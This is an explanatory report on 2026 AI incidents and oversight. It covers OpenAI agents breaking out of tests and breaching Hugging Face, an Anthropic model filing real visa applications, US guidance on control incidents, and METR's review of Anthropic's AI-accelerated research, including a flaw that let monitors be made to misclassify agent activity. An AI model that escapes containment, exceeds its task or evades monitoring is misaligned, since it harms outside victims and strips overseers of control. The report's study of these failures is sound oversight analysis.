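The most important subject missing here is how OpenAI handled the warnings. No outsider in this review asked why on-call staff let the test continue on June 27, or why those who handled the July 5 incident didn't understand what another team had seen in May. OpenAI says it is still reviewing those questions itself. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, praises the outside report but complains that OpenAI's own report showed little reflection on its decisions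 and safety culture.

Johnson also reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. OpenAI did also hire the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. An incident like this one needs both kinds of expertise, because a security firm is probably better at tracing an intruder's path, while METR's staff know more about why agents cooperate or cheat.

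Jackson and Ford stress that OpenAI, whose models had escaped, chose the investigators and decided what they could see, a weakness that is harder to fix by hiring. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting investigators, but the next company may not invite any. Cotra has said that nobody should have to rely on developers to bring in investigators voluntarily.

### What governments and companies did next

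According to Fischer and Presta, California had little basis for acting under SB 53 because no breakout so far has clearly met the law's definition of an incident. In Europe, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient. Fischer and Presta say the office then opened an investigation. But Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The office's step in October was therefore probably an inquiry short of a formal case.

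Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly rebuked OpenAI for its slowness in giving notice, and the authorities began a further investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He seems to have taken up a small breach of a statistics site more because the notice came late than because of the damage.

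The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI policy, reacted quickly to the visa applications, saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it gave Emil Michael, a senior defence official, the job of designing a way for companies to report incidents to the federal government. Immediate disclosure would have helped Australia, but it would have done little about a false tip that Anthropic didn't discover until September.

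OpenAI stopped all training and use of the unreleased model on July 25. It also began isolating its tests more strictly and using more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. A new protocol is meant to set out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, who can decide to pause a test, and who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". The protocol addresses the confusion of May and June quite directly, but it is vaguer about the mistake in Australia, because OpenAI's report sets no deadline for those notices and doesn't explain when one would be inappropriate.

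### The October guidance

On October 16, three US agencies published advice on handling such incidents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, and CISA. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

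Under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA use, a control incident is a significant action that an agent takes without direction from anyone, including its operator or an attacker, and that breaks the operator's limits on the task or weakens human oversight. It doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. A near miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one.

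| Event | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On May 8, an OpenAI agent tries to reach the internet and fails | Near miss | The attempt could have succeeded, and other agents managed it by May 26 |
| In late June, OpenAI agents take control of an internal service | Control incident | They got past the company's security, although no outsider was affected |
| An Anthropic model files real visa applications | Control incident | It left the practice task and used a live government website |
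| Amazon's researchers get past Fable 5's safeguards | Neither | People directed the model |

These definitions are far broader than California's, and under them OpenAI would have had something to report before the agents reached Hugging Face in July. The full guidance makes clear that a breakout confined to a company's own network can count as a control incident. The NSA's (2026) press release describes control incidents a little more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts", which could leave a company unsure whether such a breakout counts.

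The last three practices deal with reporting. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, practice 9 is to notify government, and practice 10 is to share information publicly. Separating them is useful because each group needs something different. On the first day, a developer could tell Services Australia which files to check. It could then send the government an account of the failed controls when it has one, and publish the general lessons after the repairs. If one document has to serve all three groups, the company is likely to withhold it until it is safe and accurate enough to publish, so the victim waits as long as everyone else.

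Hoefer adds that the guidance creates channels for sharing reports of incidents and near misses with the three agencies. It also asks companies to keep logs that an agent can't easily alter, to reconstruct what the agents did, and to find the root cause before they restart. Those records would let a developer answer a victim's questions with evidence.

The agencies also advise developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. This could help when the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did. It would help most if the developer published the contact details and staffed the channel at weekends, since July 11 and 12 were a Saturday and Sunday.

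Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. There is good reason to worry, because the guidance is voluntary. A developer that ignores practice 8 breaks no rule, and a victim gains no right to see the agent's logs, get help with repairs or recover its costs. Hugging Face had its own security team and OpenAI's cooperation. A small company without either might never learn what the agent had taken.

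The law offers victims limited help. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. A developer that stays silent is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted. A duty to notify victims directly within a short deadline, along with a right for victims to obtain the relevant logs, would help them more than another report to a regulator.

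Some responsibilities for handling AI incidents are still unsettled. In May, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing such incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from November, lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. In the Gemini case, an outside laboratory ran the test, Google made the model and three other companies suffered the break-in. A useful rule would specify whether the laboratory or Google must report the break-in first.

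## What Anthropic disclosed about AI speeding up its own research

Hugging Face could find an intruder on its own servers, but outsiders can't see for themselves how fast Anthropic's unreleased models are improving or how much of the development work AI now does. In 2026 Anthropic published some of this information and let METR, the nonprofit that had helped review the Hugging Face breach, examine much of the rest.

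The speed matters because it could compound. If Claude helps Anthropic's researchers build a better Claude sooner, the better model helps them even more, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Safety tests and legislatures don't speed up to match. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned that the process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

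Publishing the facts that would let outsiders judge this danger could also add to it. If Anthropic published which research jobs it gives to Claude, how it divides its computing power between experiments and training, and which shortcuts raised its scores most, other developers would copy whatever worked. If the danger is that AI development moves too fast, these details are an information hazard as well as a trade secret. An overall rate, such as "twice as fast as before", is much safer to publish, because rivals would learn from it that the effort works but not how to repeat it.

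### The August report and its private version

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the cause plausibly be AI rather than extra computing power or other resources. Readers of Anthropic's documents on the subject will therefore want to know how close the company is to that doubling.

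On August 14 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and internal systems, and that AI made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted "less conviction" in that rating than before, because Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show how much better the next one was.

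METR also read a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two, and the table adds the later documents.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Outside readers | Anthropic's or METR's view of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report, public version | Everyone | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | METR | Just under 2, and more likely too high than too low, though over 2 was plausible |
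| First week of November | Securities filing | Investors and everyone else | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment, with redactions | Everyone | About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| November 10 | Amended securities filing | Investors and everyone else | Anthropic has met its threshold |

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate for that indicator, but a reader could easily imagine 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani quote METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

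Anthropic would have had trouble defending this omission as a precaution against rivals. Publishing the sentence "Our best estimate is just under two, and it may already be higher" would have revealed no research method, but readers would have learned in August that the company might already have reached its own threshold.

METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is milder about the danger. METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

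### How METR measured the speed

METR's main assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures.

The published estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

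Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work could be slower.

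The data on unreleased models made a large difference to what outsiders could conclude about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models' scores make it untenable to claim that there was one jump, with the Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. He points out that someone who looked only at public models could still make that claim. Outsiders could not have obtained the internal scores through their own testing.

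METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration with some confidence. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025.

### What Anthropic cut

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the reviewers could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

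Because of the redactions, readers can examine the evidence for only one of the two conditions in Anthropic's policy. They can examine the evidence on speed, at least in outline, because METR published its analysis of the index. But Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so readers can't check whether the cause was AI or, for example, Anthropic hiring better researchers.

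Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power. METR found none that would clearly stop the acceleration over the next year. This passage is probably the hardest to decide on fairly, because a government would want to know why the speed-up might continue, while a rival could use it to learn which obstacles Anthropic had overcome.

Anthropic had the same difficulty in the spring, when it attributed the sudden jump in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to human research rather than AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which the company calls its interviews with the people involved the most direct evidence, but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". Outsiders therefore have to take Anthropic's explanation largely on trust, whether it credits its staff or its models.

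Publishing everything might not have ended the argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. But this is also a reason to want more people to read the evidence, since a second team could reach a different answer without either team making a mistake.

### What readers could do with it

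A well-informed reader could infer a lot from the one published rate. Cotra used it to estimate how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. Suppose that each used to add one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and computing power still adds one, better methods must add three, so they are improving three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Researchers need both their own labour and computing power for experiments to find better methods. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

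**Rate of finding better methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)**

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models. The two figures are close, but this is weak evidence, because each step rests on an assumption and people are poor judges of how much a tool has helped them.

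A regulator could use the rate without this arithmetic. If models improve twice as fast, a rule that requires new tests every six months allows as much progress between tests as a yearly rule did before. But the regulator would need the bottleneck analysis to judge whether the pace will double again.

Companies that build on Claude can do less. A hospital might expect bigger changes between versions and budget more for repeating its own checks, but it has no use for the redacted pages. The public method is probably enough for rival developers to make the same measurement on their own models. Citizens can ask their representatives to find out more. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

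Anthropic made its plainest statement to investors. In its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, it said on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

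Whether Anthropic expects the doubling or has already observed it matters to anyone trying to judge the danger. An expectation can turn out to be wrong, and it leaves time to prepare. If Anthropic has already observed the doubling, some of that time has gone. An investor might not care much, because they can expect faster models to bring in more revenue either way. The filing is somewhat more credible than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it. But it gave them a conclusion with little of the evidence, and the most they could do was decline to buy the shares.

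### What a reviewer can vouch for

Before METR's assessment, readers had only Anthropic's account. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report as unusually frank, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR could check part of that presumption because it read the private version, compared it with the public one and told readers where they differed. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing.

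METR's assessment is more credible if METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies supply access and tokens, the units they use to measure model use. Donors fund METR instead, and its *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see the data, and because its reputation rests on high-level access, that reputation could suffer if a company stopped inviting it.

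Readers must also trust that METR had enough time and understood what it saw. Its staff spent a total of roughly 27 working weeks on the project, far more than the six days that outside researchers had at OpenAI's offices. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic for the scores and couldn't freely rerun the tests. METR disclosed that its team disagreed about some of the results, which is reassuring because a reviewer that wanted to please the company or alarm the public would have been tempted to hide the disagreement.

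A reviewer can endorse a report's conclusion without judging whether its redactions were justified. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which also relied on unpublished evidence, it said it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. In the November assessment, METR quoted Anthropic's reason for the redactions and presented it as Anthropic's description. It would help if reviewers also stated whether each important redacted passage really could speed up a competitor, since they have read the passages and their answers would reveal almost nothing.

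### Terms of access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to design such reviews. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The paper is mainly about how companies use AI internally, but most of its design choices also apply to METR's work on research speed.

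| Design choice | Options | METR's assessment of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Systems, staff, documents | Interviews and extensive internal data; limited access to systems and unreleased models |
| Length | Fixed, flexible or continuous | 11 weeks |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an event, or unannounced | At Anthropic's invitation |
| Redaction | Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrowly defined right | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
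| Publication | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A long report without most of the best evidence |

Charnock and colleagues recommend the last of the four levels of publication, with a detailed report at least every three months. The report should give the findings, the supporting evidence, the main uncertainties and any advice the developer hasn't followed. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. METR met the condition on redactions. However, even a long report can resemble a summary if readers can't see the evidence behind its main claim.

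A paper from January 2026 on external access for capability evaluations offers a simpler scale, with minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. Evaluators with minimal access can send a model questions and read its answers, but they get little background information. Substantial access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings and more documentation. Comprehensive access adds the weights and full technical information. METR's work at Anthropic doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because METR saw a great deal of internal data but had limited access to the newest models. A developer that advertises "deep access" should therefore specify what evaluators can access.

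Reviewers with deeper access can find flaws that they would miss by sending questions from outside. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee could change a single setting to make the monitoring system misclassify the agents' activity, which made monitors much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

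An evaluator who knows that much is also a security risk. In March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. Its confidentiality policy has six levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename (METR, 2026).

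Charnock and colleagues would reduce the risk further by keeping the work on the developer's premises. Evaluators would use company computers, see only what the review requires and have their notes checked before they leave. The developer could vet them and bar them from joining a competitor for a set period. The paper cites an American rule that bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from working for a bank they supervised. That rule protects the examiner's judgement more than the bank's secrets. AI evaluators arguably need restrictions for both purposes, since an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic soon has a reason to be lenient.

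Legal risk could still deter developers from agreeing to these reviews. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's notes. While the reviews remain voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take on this risk.

### Who chooses the reviewer

On October 15 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should be expert and independent,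 which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate.

These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic decides who meets them. It can turn down a capable critic without giving a reason, whereas Europe's drug regulator mainly checks whether academics will keep data safe. A university group would struggle to lend two or three specialists for eleven weeks without pay, so donors also have a say in who reviews AI companies.

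Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, it isn't independent enough, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor that close to a client might have to step aside. Gyges thinks the arrangement could do harm by making Anthropic look supervised when it isn't.

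The best reply is METR's record of disagreeing in public. In May METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and said it was hard to get accurate answers to such questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, that looks like a good criticism.

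METR's November complaint is weaker evidence of its independence than it seems, because a company about to sell shares may not much mind hearing that it is improving faster than it had admitted, and Amodei had been warning about the same trend. The May review had no such upside for Anthropic, but the company still invited METR back, which counts in favour of both organisations.

But a reviewer that disagrees with a company can't force it to change its position, only influence it. Five days after METR's report came out, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. METR may have prompted the declaration, though Anthropic had already told investors that it might come soon. If Anthropic had kept to its August wording, METR could only have objected again.

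Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could next take a serious concern to a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if nobody acted. The outside auditors or evaluators that companies pledged to work with under the White House accord could follow the same steps. When the concern is about the speed of research, there is a good case for involving the government from the start. Anthropic says it made the redactions because the redacted material could accelerate other AI developers. A government evaluator such as CAISI doesn't build competing models, so that reason doesn't justify keeping the full report from it unless Anthropic expects the agency to leak it.
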